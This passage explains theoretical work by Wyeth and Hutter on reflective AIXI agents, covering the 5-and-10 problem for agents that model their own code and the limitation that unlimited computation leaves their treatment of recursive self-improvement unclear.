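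A self-model also brings back the problem of the $5 and the $10, which AIXI avoids. An agent that reads its own code and becomes almost certain that it will take the $5 must still estimate what it would get by taking the $10. Wyeth notes that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero. But its estimate would then depend on the few unlikely hypotheses in which it takes the $10. If most of these involve a malfunction that also destroys the money, the agent will expect to get nothing from taking the $10. Wyeth leaves open what happens as such probabilities approach zero.

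All these agents also have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it makes it unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of a system improves itself further. Like AIXI, the agent has no use for a faster program, and Wyeth points out that an agent of this kind would not need a calculator or a scratchpad either. These agents can predict what they would do after a rewrite, but the theory gives them no way to value the computing time it would save. Wyeth had hoped to extend the theory to limited agents by having an AIXI-like agent send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but gave this up because the adviser was too powerful for the problem to be interesting.
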